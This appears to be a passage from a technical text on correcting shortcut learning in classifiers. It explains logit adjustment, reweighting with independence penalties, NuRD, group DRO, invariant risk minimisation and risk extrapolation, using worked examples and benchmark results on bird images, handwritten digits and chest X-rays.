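The simplest implementation trains a network in the ordinary way and subtracts the term afterwards. It needs the value of S for each new input. The alternative is to put the term in the training loss:

−ln [ exp(h_y(x) + ln P(y | s)) / Σ_y′ exp(h_y′(x) + ln P(y′ | s)) ],

where h_y(x) is the network's logit for label y. Training adds ln P(y | s) to each logit, using the recorded value of S, and prediction uses h alone. New inputs therefore need no recorded S.

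Adding the term keeps h from learning the shortcut. The loss is lowest when the sum of h and the added term matches the training log-probabilities, so h has to learn whatever the term does not supply. In the small example, the added term gives odds of 9 whenever S=1. The true training odds for C=0 and S=1 are 3, so h has to contribute a factor of 1/3, as in the table above. If h also learned the shortcut, the sum would count it twice and the loss would rise.

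The loss can also be written as

ln [ 1 + Σ_{y′≠y} (P(y′ | s) / P(y | s)) · exp(h_y′(x) − h_y(x)) ].

For an example with S=1 and Y=0, the ratio in front of the exponential is 9. To reach a given loss, the margin by which h favours the correct label must be ln 9, or about 2.2, larger than under the ordinary loss. For an example with S=1 and Y=1, the ratio is 1/9, and the margin can be about 2.2 smaller. Liu and colleagues measured these margins on coloured digits and Waterbirds. ERM produced larger margins in the majority groups, while the corrected loss produced much larger ones in the minority groups.

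Menon and colleagues warn against using both implementations at once. In the small example, doing so would subtract ln 9 twice, so the predictor would always predict the opposite of S and would be 10% accurate on the training distribution.

Applying the correction after training or in the loss gives the same predictor if training finds the exact minimum of a convex loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the two can reach different solutions. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Menon and colleagues measured a balanced error of 61.6% for ERM, 58.2% with the correction after training and 56.1% with the correction in the loss. Sun and colleagues put the correction in the loss because they expected that a network trained in the ordinary way on a strong shortcut might not learn good content features, which subtracting a number from its logits cannot supply.

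Correcting after training also requires accurate probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose a network doubles every log-odds in the small example. For C=0 and S=1, its odds are then 9 instead of 3, and subtracting ln 9 from the log-odds leaves even odds. If the network were any more overconfident, the corrected predictor would still follow S. Multiplying the subtracted term by a factor τ can correct for this. Here τ = 2 gives odds of 9/81, or 1/9, which again favours the label that C indicates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the best value of τ reduced the balanced error from 22.6% to 19.1%.

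Sun and colleagues instead calibrated the probabilities by dividing all logits by one number and adding a separate offset for each group. They fitted these values to held-out labelled data from the training distribution. Without this step, all the methods they compared in an experiment on chest X-rays had a lower AUC and more variable results.

Hong and Yang tested the corrected loss on handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own background colour. When 99% of the training images had the usual colour, ordinary training reached 90.8% accuracy on data without that correlation, and the corrected loss reached 96.3%. At 99.9%, ordinary training reached 11.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the corrected loss reached 76.8%. The correction helped most when the shortcut was strongest, but it could not make up for having so few images with unusual colours.

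In the X-ray experiment, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on data where the diagnosis was strongly correlated with the patient's sex, then tested them on 21 distributions with different correlations. The ERM classifier's AUC fell steadily as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the logit-adjusted classifier's AUC stayed about the same. On four standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds, logit adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 2.6 to 11.1 percentage points. The gain was smallest on Waterbirds, where accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.4%, partly because Sun and colleagues had already used worst-group accuracy to choose the settings for ERM.

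### When the shortcut value is uncertain

Some inputs do not reveal S clearly. The correction then has to consider every value S might have. The formula follows from the definition of group-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in all groups:

(1/KL) Σ_y Σ_s P(f(X) = y | Y=y, S=s),

where K is the number of labels and L the number of shortcut values. Answering y for an input x adds P(x | y, s) to the accuracy of each group with label y. The best answer is therefore the label with the largest total Σ_s P(x | y, s), which by Bayes' rule is the label with the largest value of

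Σ_s P_train(y, s | x) / P_train(y, s).

Liu and colleagues prove this result. To apply it, one can train a network to predict the label and the shortcut jointly, as Sun and colleagues do, with four classes in the small example. One then divides each group's predicted probability by the group's share of the training data and adds the results for each label. If S is readable, only one value of s has a non-zero probability, and the formula reduces to the subtraction above.

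For example, suppose S is visible only through a blurred mark that indicates the correct value 80% of the time, regardless of the label and content. In one case, C=1 and the mark indicates S=1.

| Group | Predicted probability | Share of training data | Probability divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y=1, S=1 | 87.1% | 45% | 1.94 |
| Y=1, S=0 | 2.4% | 5% | 0.48 |
| Y=0, S=1 | 3.2% | 5% | 0.65 |
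| Y=0, S=0 | 7.3% | 45% | 0.16 |

The total is 2.42 for Y=1 and 0.81 for Y=0, so the corrected odds are 3, the same as C alone implies. Assuming that S=1 and subtracting ln 9 would instead divide the network's odds of 8.5 by 9, giving 0.95 and changing the prediction to 0 even though C=1. The network's odds are below 27 because they already reflect the possibility that the mark is wrong, and subtracting the full ln 9 ignores this.

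In real data, a shortcut can be easier to predict than the label. Sun and colleagues used the output of a pretrained X-ray model to predict a patient's sex (the shortcut) with an AUC of 0.973 and pleural effusion (the label) with an AUC of 0.861.

A loss is Fisher consistent for a performance measure if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, gives the best classifier by that measure. Menon and colleagues prove that their corrected loss is Fisher consistent for the balanced error. Liu and colleagues extend this result to group-balanced accuracy when S is readable. Tsirigotis and colleagues prove a weaker result, that their loss maximises a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy. They start from the task of predicting the label and shortcut together, which gives a lower bound because a classifier can't get both right more often than it gets the label right.

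None of these results guarantees the highest worst-group accuracy. If one label is much harder to recognise than the other, the classifier with the highest average accuracy over groups may still do badly on the harder label.

### What each assumption contributes

The subtraction gives the right predictor for data in which the groups are equally common if P(x | y, s) is stable, the training data have overlap, and S is readable. The formula that sums over shortcut values needs only the first two assumptions.

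Without overlap, some group has a training share of zero, so the logarithm of that share is undefined and the training data contain no direct evidence of what the group's inputs look like. A small group is less of a problem for the correction. With only 56 waterbirds on land, the standard error of the logarithm of that group's share is about 0.13, which is small compared with the typical correction. But it is much harder for a network to learn from 56 pictures what waterbirds on land look like.

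Tsirigotis and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of coloured objects, leaving out half of the combinations of shape and colour. In a test that included every combination, ERM classified 47.7% of shapes correctly, while their method, which used logit adjustment with estimated colour labels, reached 80.5%. They attribute the improvement to their added self-supervised pretraining, so this is not evidence that logit adjustment can compensate for a lack of overlap.

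These assumptions do not imply that the corrected predictor ignores S, because P(x | y, s) still contains s. For S to drop out, C must be independent of S given Y, and the link between S and Y must be purely spurious. Then

P(x | y, s) = P(C | y) · P(x | C, s),

and the second factor is the same for every label. The corrected odds depend only on P(C | y). Matton and colleagues show that under these conditions the log-odds from ordinary training are the log-odds of the best shortcut-invariant predictor plus

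ln [ P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0) ].

Subtracting ln P(s | y) from each logit removes exactly this term.

The earlier example of electrocardiograms from children and adults does not meet these conditions. Let S be the age group, and suppose a feature of the trace agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time in adults and 60% of the time in children. After the correction for equal groups, the feature gives odds of 9 to 1 in an adult and 1.5 to 1 in a child for the diagnosis it indicates. The prediction no longer uses how common the disease was in each age group, but it still uses age to interpret the trace. The classifier is still the best predictor for equally common groups, but its accuracy depends on the mix of patients. It is 75% accurate with equal numbers of adults and children, and 66% accurate if 80% of patients are children.

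Sun and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the whole input is one binary value that equals 1 if Y=1 or S=1. When the input is 1, the corrected odds for Y=1 are 2 to 1, so the classifier predicts Y=1 and is wrong about every case with Y=0 and S=1. They argue that such interference is less likely in images and long texts, which can contain separate traces of the label and the shortcut. This is plausible for birds pasted onto backgrounds, but the electrocardiogram example shows that interference can also occur when the input is detailed.

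### In what sense the correction is causal

The derivation uses only Bayes' rule, which does not involve causes. The causal graph is needed to justify the assumption that P(x | y, s) stays the same. In the graph Hong and Yang use for the proof in their appendix, Y and S both cause X. If that graph is correct, a different mix of hospitals or a different rule for selecting cases by label and shortcut can change P(y, s) without changing how a given label and shortcut value produce an image.

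When the input causes the label, this justification fails. In the earlier product-review example, all the positive reviews were about books, and 64% of the helpful positive reviews mentioned a rival product. If half of the positive reviews were about clothes instead, that figure would be 70%, even though readers judged each kind of review as before. P(x | y, s) changes because it depends on the product type as well as how readers vote.

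We cannot tell from the training data whether the justification holds, because all four worlds described earlier produce the table in the small example. Logit adjustment would remove S even in the world where S causes Y.

Sun and colleagues say the central weakness of their approach is the assumption that P(x | y, s) is stable. They note that this assumption becomes more plausible as S records more of what varies between settings, such as age, sex and type of scanner. But each added factor multiplies the number of groups. Five binary factors and a binary label give 64 groups, and overlap requires training examples in every one.

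## How do reweighting and independence penalties remove a labelled shortcut?

Reweighting makes some training examples count more so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. Like logit adjustment, it needs overlap and a recorded value of S for every training example. Used alone, it makes training noisier, which is one reason to combine it with an independence penalty.

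### Turning training averages into balanced averages

An example with label y and shortcut value s receives the weight

u(y, s) = P(y) · P(s) / P(y, s).

Each data point's weight is the share of the data its group would have if S and Y were independent, divided by the group's actual share. In the small example, each of the four groups would have 25% under independence. The two groups with 45% each get a weight of 0.56, and the two with 5% each get a weight of 5.

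Let R(s, y) again be the average loss in a group. The weighted training loss is

Σ P(y, s) · u(y, s) · R(s, y) = Σ P(y) · P(s) · R(s, y),

where both sums run over the groups. The right-hand side is the average loss on the balanced distribution. The equality holds for any classifier, as long as P(x | y, s) is the same in both distributions.

Under these weights, the loss of the ERM predictor in the small example rises from 0.28 to 0.99, while the loss of the predictor that uses C alone stays at 0.56. Training on the weighted data therefore selects C. Among the cases with C=0 and S=1, those with Y=1 make up 11.25% of all training data and those with Y=0 make up 3.75%, so the odds of Y=1 are 3. The weights change these shares to 6.25% and 18.75%, which makes the odds 1/3, the same as after logit adjustment.

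The agreement is general. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the weighted loss gives label y a probability proportional to

Σ_s u(y, s) · P_train(y, s | x).

If the input reveals S, this weighting is equivalent to subtracting ln P(s | y) from the logits. Using weights of 1/P(y, s) instead gives the formula for group-balanced accuracy from the previous section. Reweighting and logit adjustment therefore have the same ideal target, but reweighting does not need a separate formula for inputs that do not reveal S.

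With limited data, they differ because a few examples with large weights dominate the weighted average and make it noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each example's weight. In the small example it is 36% of the data, so 10,000 weighted examples give an average about as precise as roughly 3,600 unweighted ones would. If S agreed with Y 99% of the time, it would be 4%.

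*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways to balance a training set: discarding examples from large groups, repeating examples from small ones, and sampling examples in proportion to their weights. In the small example, discarding would leave 20% of the data, and balancing only the labels or only the shortcut values would change nothing because both are already split evenly.

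(All of this concerns the objective. According to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), reweighting is ineffective for networks large enough to fit every training example, a problem that a later section takes up.)

### Adding a penalty to the weighted loss

Makar and colleagues combine the weights with a penalty. In their anti-causal graph, Y and S both affect the input X and are correlated, but neither causes the other. Y affects X only through C, and X determines C exactly.

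Under these assumptions, the best predictor for the balanced distribution is also the best risk-invariant predictor for the whole shift family. It uses only C, because when S and Y are independent, the rest of the input adds nothing about Y once C is known. Its loss therefore depends only on P(C | Y) and P(Y), which are the same throughout the family, so it is risk-invariant. A risk-invariant predictor that did better on some other distribution would also do better on the balanced one, which is impossible.

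Weights alone would therefore be enough with unlimited data. The penalty is there to reduce the noise. On the balanced distribution C is independent of S, so a network's internal representation of the input, φ(X), should be independent of S too. Makar and colleagues minimise

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ(X) given S=0, φ(X) given S=1),

where h is the network's final classifier, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the MMD is the distance between distributions defined earlier. The MMD also uses the weights, so it compares the two distributions as they would be in balanced data.

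For a linear classifier, the penalty limits how far the coefficient vector can extend along Δ, the difference between the average input with S=0 and the average input with S=1 in balanced data. If the MMD is at most τ, the part of the vector that points along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. For pictures of birds, Δ is roughly the difference between an average water background and an average land background. The restriction leaves the classifier fewer ways to fit noise and never excludes the best risk-invariant predictor, so the penalty can help even if the training data were already balanced.

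Without the weights, the penalty excludes that predictor, because it becomes the marginal penalty, which is wrong for anti-causal data. In the small example, the weights make C=1 equally common for both values of S, so following C incurs no penalty. Makar and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that, when S and Y are correlated in training, the unweighted MMD of the best risk-invariant predictor is above zero. Any limit on the MMD below that value then reduces accuracy.

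The penalty conditional on Y avoids this bias without weights, but its estimates are noisier. This is a particular problem for neural networks because they train on small batches. If only 10% of examples have Y=1, a batch of 16 contains about one or two of them, which is too few to compare two distributions.

A network can overfit the penalty and have a low MMD on the training data but a higher one on new data. To choose α, Makar and colleagues therefore select models in two steps. First, they compute each model's weighted MMD on five held-out parts of the data and discard every model whose average differs significantly from zero. Then they pick the remaining model that predicts best. The test is weak with just five measurements, so a model can also pass because its measurements are noisy.

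### Weights can undo a penalty in the causal direction

The argument for combining weights with a marginal penalty assumes the anti-causal graph. If the graph is instead causal with confounding, the marginal penalty is correct without weights, and Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing the data makes it incorrect.

In the earlier product-review example, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones mention a rival product (C). Weighting makes sentiment (S) independent of helpful votes (Y) by giving more weight to unhelpful positive reviews, which rarely mention a rival, and to helpful negative reviews, which usually do. As a result, 40% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones mention a rival in the weighted data. A marginal penalty would now discourage the classifier from using C.

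Schrouff and colleagues found this conflict in an experiment on Amazon reviews with an artificial shortcut. With the marginal penalty on the original data, accuracy became nearly constant across test sets with different correlations. On balanced data, medium penalties made it less constant, and accuracy was lower overall. Balancing without a penalty produced a stable but not very useful model, which was 57.4% accurate on its own training distribution and 58.3% accurate without the correlation.

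Balancing worked as the theory predicts in an anti-causal task with handwritten digits, where Schrouff and colleagues added coloured noise to the top of each image as the shortcut. On test data where the noise was uncorrelated with the label, worst-group accuracy was 38.0% after training on the original data and 83.6% after training on balanced data. When they added a second shortcut and balanced only for the first, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%.

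### Birds and X-rays

Makar and colleagues tested their method on their own version of Waterbirds, which used gulls and warblers and matched the background to the bird 90% of the time. They trained networks on 20 versions of the data and varied the correlation in the test images. The weighted penalty gave the highest AUC, especially when the test correlation was far from the training one. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting did best. The penalty also helped when the training data were balanced, as the linear theory suggests, but that advantage disappeared when they used all the available backgrounds, including water scenes that were hard to tell from land.

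Their second experiment used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. They removed women without pneumonia from the training data until 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUC on test data with the same correlation and on test data where half of each sex had pneumonia. REx (risk extrapolation) penalises differences in loss between parts of the training data, without reweighting examples.

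| Training method | AUC without the correlation | AUC with the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and weighted MMD penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| MMD penalty conditional on the label | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Unweighted MMD penalty | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| REx | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Adding the penalty to the weights raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75 when the correlation disappeared and barely lowered it when the correlation remained. The unweighted penalty made performance more stable but less accurate, which fits the argument about bias. Oddly, ordinary training did worse than weighting even where the correlation remained, although using the patient's sex should have helped there. Its standard errors were the largest in the table, at more than 0.06 over five runs, so its AUC of 0.62 is a rough figure.

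### When a feature mixes the label and the shortcut

Makar and colleagues assume that the input contains C in a form that S does not affect. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, drop this assumption. Their shift family is

P′(Y, S, X) = P(Y) · P′(S | Y) · P(X | Y, S),

where only the middle factor changes. They show that a predictor trained on balanced data can then do worse than one that ignores the input altogether.

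In their example, Y is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The shortcut is S = aY + noise, where a measures how strongly S follows Y and can change in use. The input consists of two features:

X₁ = Y − S + noise, with noise variance 1.5

X₂ = Y + S + noise, with noise variance 0.5.

The noise in S also has variance 0.5. In balanced data, a is 0, so S only adds error to both features. Adding X₁ and X₂ with equal coefficients would cancel S. But X₂ is more precise, so the best predictor for balanced data gives it more weight, and some of S remains. The prediction is approximately 0.70Y + 0.17S + noise.

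As long as S is unrelated to Y, that remainder does little harm. But if a = −4, the two terms cancel and the prediction is pure noise. The table compares the average squared error of several predictors.

| Predictor | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data with a = 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 3.10 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Uses only X₁ + X₂ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
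| Trained on balanced data, with S as an extra input | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Ignores the input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Balancing removed the direct link between S and Y, but a feature that mixes them can still predict Y in a way that depends on a. The same problem occurs in the previous section's example, where the whole input equals 1 if Y=1 or S=1.

The problem disappears in the fourth row because a predictor that knows S can add it to X₁ and subtract it from X₂, which leaves two clean measurements of Y. The same is true if the predictor can read S from the input. This failure therefore does not occur when a photograph clearly shows its background, but it might when a scanner subtly changes every pixel.

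### Representations that leave nothing for the shortcut to add

If a predictor relies on a mixed feature, knowing the exact value of S would improve its prediction in balanced data. Puli and colleagues therefore look for a representation r(X) that they call uncorrelating, which means that Y is independent of S given r(X) on the balanced distribution. The sum X₁ + X₂ is uncorrelating because it equals 2Y plus noise, but the pair (X₁, X₂) is not.

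For an uncorrelating representation, Bayes' rule gives

P_balanced(y | r(x)) = P(y) · P(r(x) | y, s) / Σ_y′ P(y′) · P(r(x) | y′, s)

for any value s that is possible given r(x). Everything on the right is the same across the shift family. Puli and colleagues use this to prove that the resulting predictor never has a higher expected logarithmic loss than ignoring the input, however S and Y are related in use.

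A constant representation also satisfies that guarantee, so the method needs a way to choose a good one. Suppose there is an uncorrelating representation r* such that, once r*(X) and S are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about Y. The paper's main theorem states that r* then performs at least as well as every other uncorrelating representation on every distribution in the family. In balanced data, r* also has the most information about Y of any uncorrelating representation, and any other with equally much information performs equally well. For telling cows from penguins, either a picture of the animal cut out from its background or the number of legs would qualify as r*.

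This turns a question about unknown future distributions into one that can be answered with balanced data. However, the theorem assumes that r* exists, and it compares r* only with other uncorrelating representations, not with predictors that exploit S.

### Nuisance-randomised distillation

The resulting method is nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), where "nuisance" means the shortcut. Its first step produces balanced data in one of two ways. Reweighting-NuRD weights each example by P(y)/P(y | s), which equals u(y, s). Generative-NuRD trains a model of P(x | y, s), draws labels and shortcut values independently, and uses the model to generate an input for each pair.

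In NuRD, S can be as complex as a strip of pixels. Counting groups is then infeasible, so a network has to estimate P(y | s). If that network memorised its training examples, it would give each example's label a probability of 1, the weights would no longer depend on s, and the correlation would remain. Puli and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into parts and computing the weights for each part with a network trained on the others.

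The second step, distillation, trains the representation and the classifier on the balanced data by maximising

E[ln p(y | r(x))] − λ · I([Y, r(X)]; S).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. A second network, the critic, estimates it by learning to distinguish real combinations of y, r(x) and s from ones in which s comes from a different example.

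This penalty is stricter than the theory requires, because it makes r(X) itself independent of S. Under the weaker condition, training could settle on representations that contain only the shortcut and noise, which are uncorrelating but useless. The stricter condition rules these out, but it also rules out some useful representations. In the electrocardiogram example, it would stop a classifier from using the patient's age to interpret the trace. Puli and colleagues prove that in some families the stricter condition makes the best allowed predictor strictly worse.

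One NuRD experiment closely matches the small example. The training images were handwritten zeros and ones, coloured so that the shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and the colour 90% of the time. The test reversed the colours. ERM was 10% accurate, reweighting-NuRD 75% and generative-NuRD 68%. The first two figures exactly match the accuracies calculated for following S (here, colour) and following C (here, shape).

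The Waterbirds experiment used the outer 14 pixels of each image as S, so nobody had to label or cut out the backgrounds. The background matched the bird 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. ERM reached 66% accuracy and reweighting-NuRD reached 83%, compared with 90% for a network trained on images that were balanced from the start. Generative-NuRD failed because classifiers trained on its generated images did no better than chance on real ones.

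They also mixed X-rays from CheXpert and another public collection, MIMIC, so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy cases from CheXpert. They used the border of the image, which shows no lung, as S. When the sources were reversed in the test, ERM was 37% accurate, generative-NuRD 41% and reweighting-NuRD 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Puli and colleagues consider all of these too low for clinical use. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the border may not capture every difference between the two sources. The main experiments compare NuRD only with ERM, so they do not separate the effect of the weights from that of the penalty.

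### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the same group labels but no causal graph. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the largest average loss in any group:

min_f max_(y,s) R(s, y).

Minimising the loss on the worst group is equivalent to minimising the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups, including mixtures whose label frequencies differ from those in training. This guarantee across mixtures still assumes that each group's inputs have the same distribution in use as in training.

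Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, whatever the group's size, while the network trains on the weighted loss. In the small example this gives the same result as balanced training, because the predictor that uses C alone has the same loss in every group and no predictor has a lower worst-group loss. The results differ in the case where the input equals 1 if Y=1 or S=1. When the input is 1, balanced training gives odds of 2 to 1 for Y=1, while group DRO gives even odds because that minimises the worst-group loss.

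For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always reproduces the group DRO solution, but Sagawa and colleagues show that there may be none for non-convex losses. They also compared group DRO with weights inversely proportional to group size. Worst-group accuracy differed little on Waterbirds, at 91.4% with group DRO and 88.0% with the fixed weights. On MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, it was 77.7% with group DRO, 64.8% with the fixed weights and 66.4% with ERM. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the smallest group in MNLI. These results required early stopping or strong limits on the network's coefficients. With standard training on celebrity photographs, group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%.

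Group DRO also needs a small number of well-defined groups. If S were the border of an image, almost every group would contain a single example. Puli and colleagues point out that minimising the worst group's loss would then encourage the network to memorise the training data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a variant that also varies the weights of individual examples within each group, for cases where the groups capture the shortcut imperfectly.

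## How does invariant risk minimisation find stable features?

The methods described so far need a recorded value of the shortcut for every training example. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only a record of which environment each example came from, such as the hospital that took the X-ray. It keeps features whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment and discards features whose relationship varies. The idea comes from statistical research on discovering causes.

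### Testing sets of variables for stability

Suppose several measured variables might influence Y, and the data come from several environments. If no environment changes how Y responds to its direct causes, then the distribution of Y given all of those causes is the same in every environment, whatever else changes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this property to search for the causes, a method called invariant causal prediction.

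The method tests whether each subset of the variables predicts Y in the same way in every environment. One version fits a single linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The method reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a truly stable subset, the full set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. When the full set passes, every reported variable is one of the causes, so the method reports a variable that is not a cause at most 5% of the time.

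Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more in the experiments where other genes had been disabled. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a candidate cause of the first gene's activity.

The method is conservative, and with only one environment it identifies no causes, because the empty subset passes. Peters and colleagues prove that it finds all the causes in linear models with normally distributed noise if, for example, every variable other than Y is shifted on its own in some environment. For typical parameter values, shifting a single well-placed cause can be enough.

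Invariant causal prediction does not suit images. It tests every subset of the input variables, and even ten variables have 1,024 subsets. It also requires the variables themselves to be candidate causes, which individual pixels are not.

### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a learned representation of the input, Φ(x), and a classifier w that takes it as input. IRM solves

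min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ),

subject to: w minimises R^e(w′ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training environment e.

Here R^e is the average loss in environment e. The outer level of the problem minimises the total loss. The inner level requires that retraining the classifier on any single environment, with the representation fixed, would not reduce its loss there. For the logarithmic loss and an unrestricted classifier, this means that P(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in every environment. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes this condition as the independence of Y and the environment given Φ(X).

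Suppose the data in the small example come from two equally large hospitals. S agrees with Y 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second, while C agrees with Y 75% of the time in both. The last column gives the average loss of the best predictor for the pooled data.

| Features kept | Input | P(Y=1), first hospital | P(Y=1), second hospital | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
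| C | C=1 | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| S | S=1 | 90% | 80% | 0.42 |
| C and S | C=1, S=1 | 96.4% | 92.3% | 0.35 |

Only the first two rows satisfy the constraint, and C has the lower loss of the two, so IRM selects C. ERM selects the last row.

IRM is also more lenient than invariant causal prediction about noise. In a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

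X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. The best prediction from both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, but the best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both. IRM therefore accepts X₁, although invariant causal prediction rejects it because the size of the prediction errors differs between the environments.

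### Replacing the constraint with a gradient

The exact problem is hard to solve, since checking the constraint means training a separate classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Φ now produces the logit directly, and w is a single number fixed at 1. In principle, fixing w doesn't limit the predictions the model can make, because Φ can do whatever a separate classifier would have done. If w were free, training could drive the penalty towards zero without changing the predictions, by shrinking Φ and enlarging w to compensate.

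The derivative measures whether scaling all the logits slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. It is zero if w = 1 is already optimal there. The distance between w and the best classifier for each environment would be a more obvious penalty, but it gives training no useful gradient towards the correct solution. In the regression example, if Φ gives X₂ a tiny weight, the best classifier compensates with a huge coefficient. The distance is therefore huge near the correct solution and zero only at the solution itself.

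To see the gradient penalty at work, take a predictor that uses only S. In the pooled data S is right 85% of the time, so its logit is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, when S=1 and −1.73 when S=0. In a hospital where S is right with probability q, the derivative is

1.73 × (0.85 − q),

which is −0.087 in the first hospital and +0.087 in the second. The predictor is underconfident in the first, so larger logits would help, and overconfident in the second. A predictor that uses only C has logits of ±ln 3. It is exactly as confident as it should be in both hospitals, so both of its derivatives are zero.

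However, the S predictor has the lower loss. Its loss is 0.336 in the first hospital and 0.509 in the second, a total of 0.845. The C predictor has a loss of 0.562 in each, a total of 1.125. Choosing C therefore increases the loss by 0.279 but avoids a penalty of λ × (0.087² + 0.087²), or 0.015λ. The sum of loss and penalty is lower for C only if λ is greater than about 19.

Training can also combine the two features. If we code each feature as +1 or −1 and minimise the objective over all weighted sums of C and S, the best predictor follows S when the two disagree until λ reaches about 22, and follows C after that. It still gives S some weight at any finite λ. At λ = 1,000, S moves the log-odds by about 0.16, compared with 1.73 under ERM.

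The required λ depends on how much the environments differ. If S were right 85.5% of the time in one hospital and 84.5% in the other, the derivatives would be ten times smaller and their squares a hundred times smaller, so C would beat S only if λ exceeded about 1,900. If S were equally reliable in both, no λ would be large enough. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, varied this gap in experiments on text and found that accuracy after the shortcut was reversed tended to rise as the gap widened. Arjovsky and colleagues' published sample code weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the prediction error.

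Noise in the penalty matters because the penalty is weighted so heavily. The square of a noisy derivative estimate is too large on average, even when the true derivative is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by estimating the derivative on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the two estimates. On the coloured digits described earlier, IRMv1 was 66.9% accurate after the reversal, compared with 17.1% for ERM.

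### Penalising unequal losses

A predictor that relies on S also has different losses in the two hospitals, which suggests a simpler penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced risk extrapolation (REx), whose main version minimises

Σ_e R^e + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and m is the number of environments. For the S predictor, the two losses have a variance of 0.0075. For the C predictor they are equal. C therefore beats S once β exceeds about 37.

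The name comes from a second version, which minimises the worst weighted sum of the losses,

max Σ_e λ_e R^e,

where the weights λ_e sum to 1 and none is below a chosen limit, λ_min. With a limit of zero, this is group DRO with environments as the groups, and it protects only against mixtures of the training environments. In the small example, the worst such mixture is the second hospital, where S is still right 80% of the time, so the classifier still follows S.

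Negative weights extend the range to imaginary hospitals where S is less reliable. With weights of −1 on the first hospital and 2 on the second, S is right 70% of the time (2 × 80% − 90% = 70%), and the best predictor still uses it to some extent. With weights of −3 and 4, S is right 50% of the time and carries no information. If the lower limit on the weights is −3 or below, C alone is the best choice. On the coloured digits, accuracy after the reversal was 22.3% for the version without negative weights and 68.7% for the variance penalty.

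Equal losses can be enough to identify causes. In a linear model, if a predictor's coefficients are wrong, its loss is a quadratic function of the value at which an intervention fixes a variable, so at most two values can give the same loss. Requiring equal losses under three different interventions on every input therefore rules out all predictors except the one with the true causal coefficients. However, the proof assumes that the label is equally predictable for all inputs. In the regression example above, the correct predictor has an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so REx penalises it, although IRM does not. If one hospital has worse scanners, REx can equalise the losses by making predictions worse at the hospital with better scanners.

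REx has an advantage when the mix of inputs changes between environments but P(Y | X) does not. The full set of input features then satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM has nothing to correct, whereas REx shifts weight towards the environment where the classifier does badly. In versions of the coloured digits where the environments also differed in their mix of digits or shades, REx's variance penalty beat IRMv1.

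### Stable features need not be causes

If its tests are right, invariant causal prediction reports only causes, but a stable set can also include variables that are not causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes exactly which sets of variables are stable. If no environment changes how Y responds to its direct causes, and the environments meet two further conditions, then a set is stable if and only if it contains every direct cause of Y and nothing that Y affects. The direct causes are therefore the smallest stable set, and adding an irrelevant variable to them gives another.

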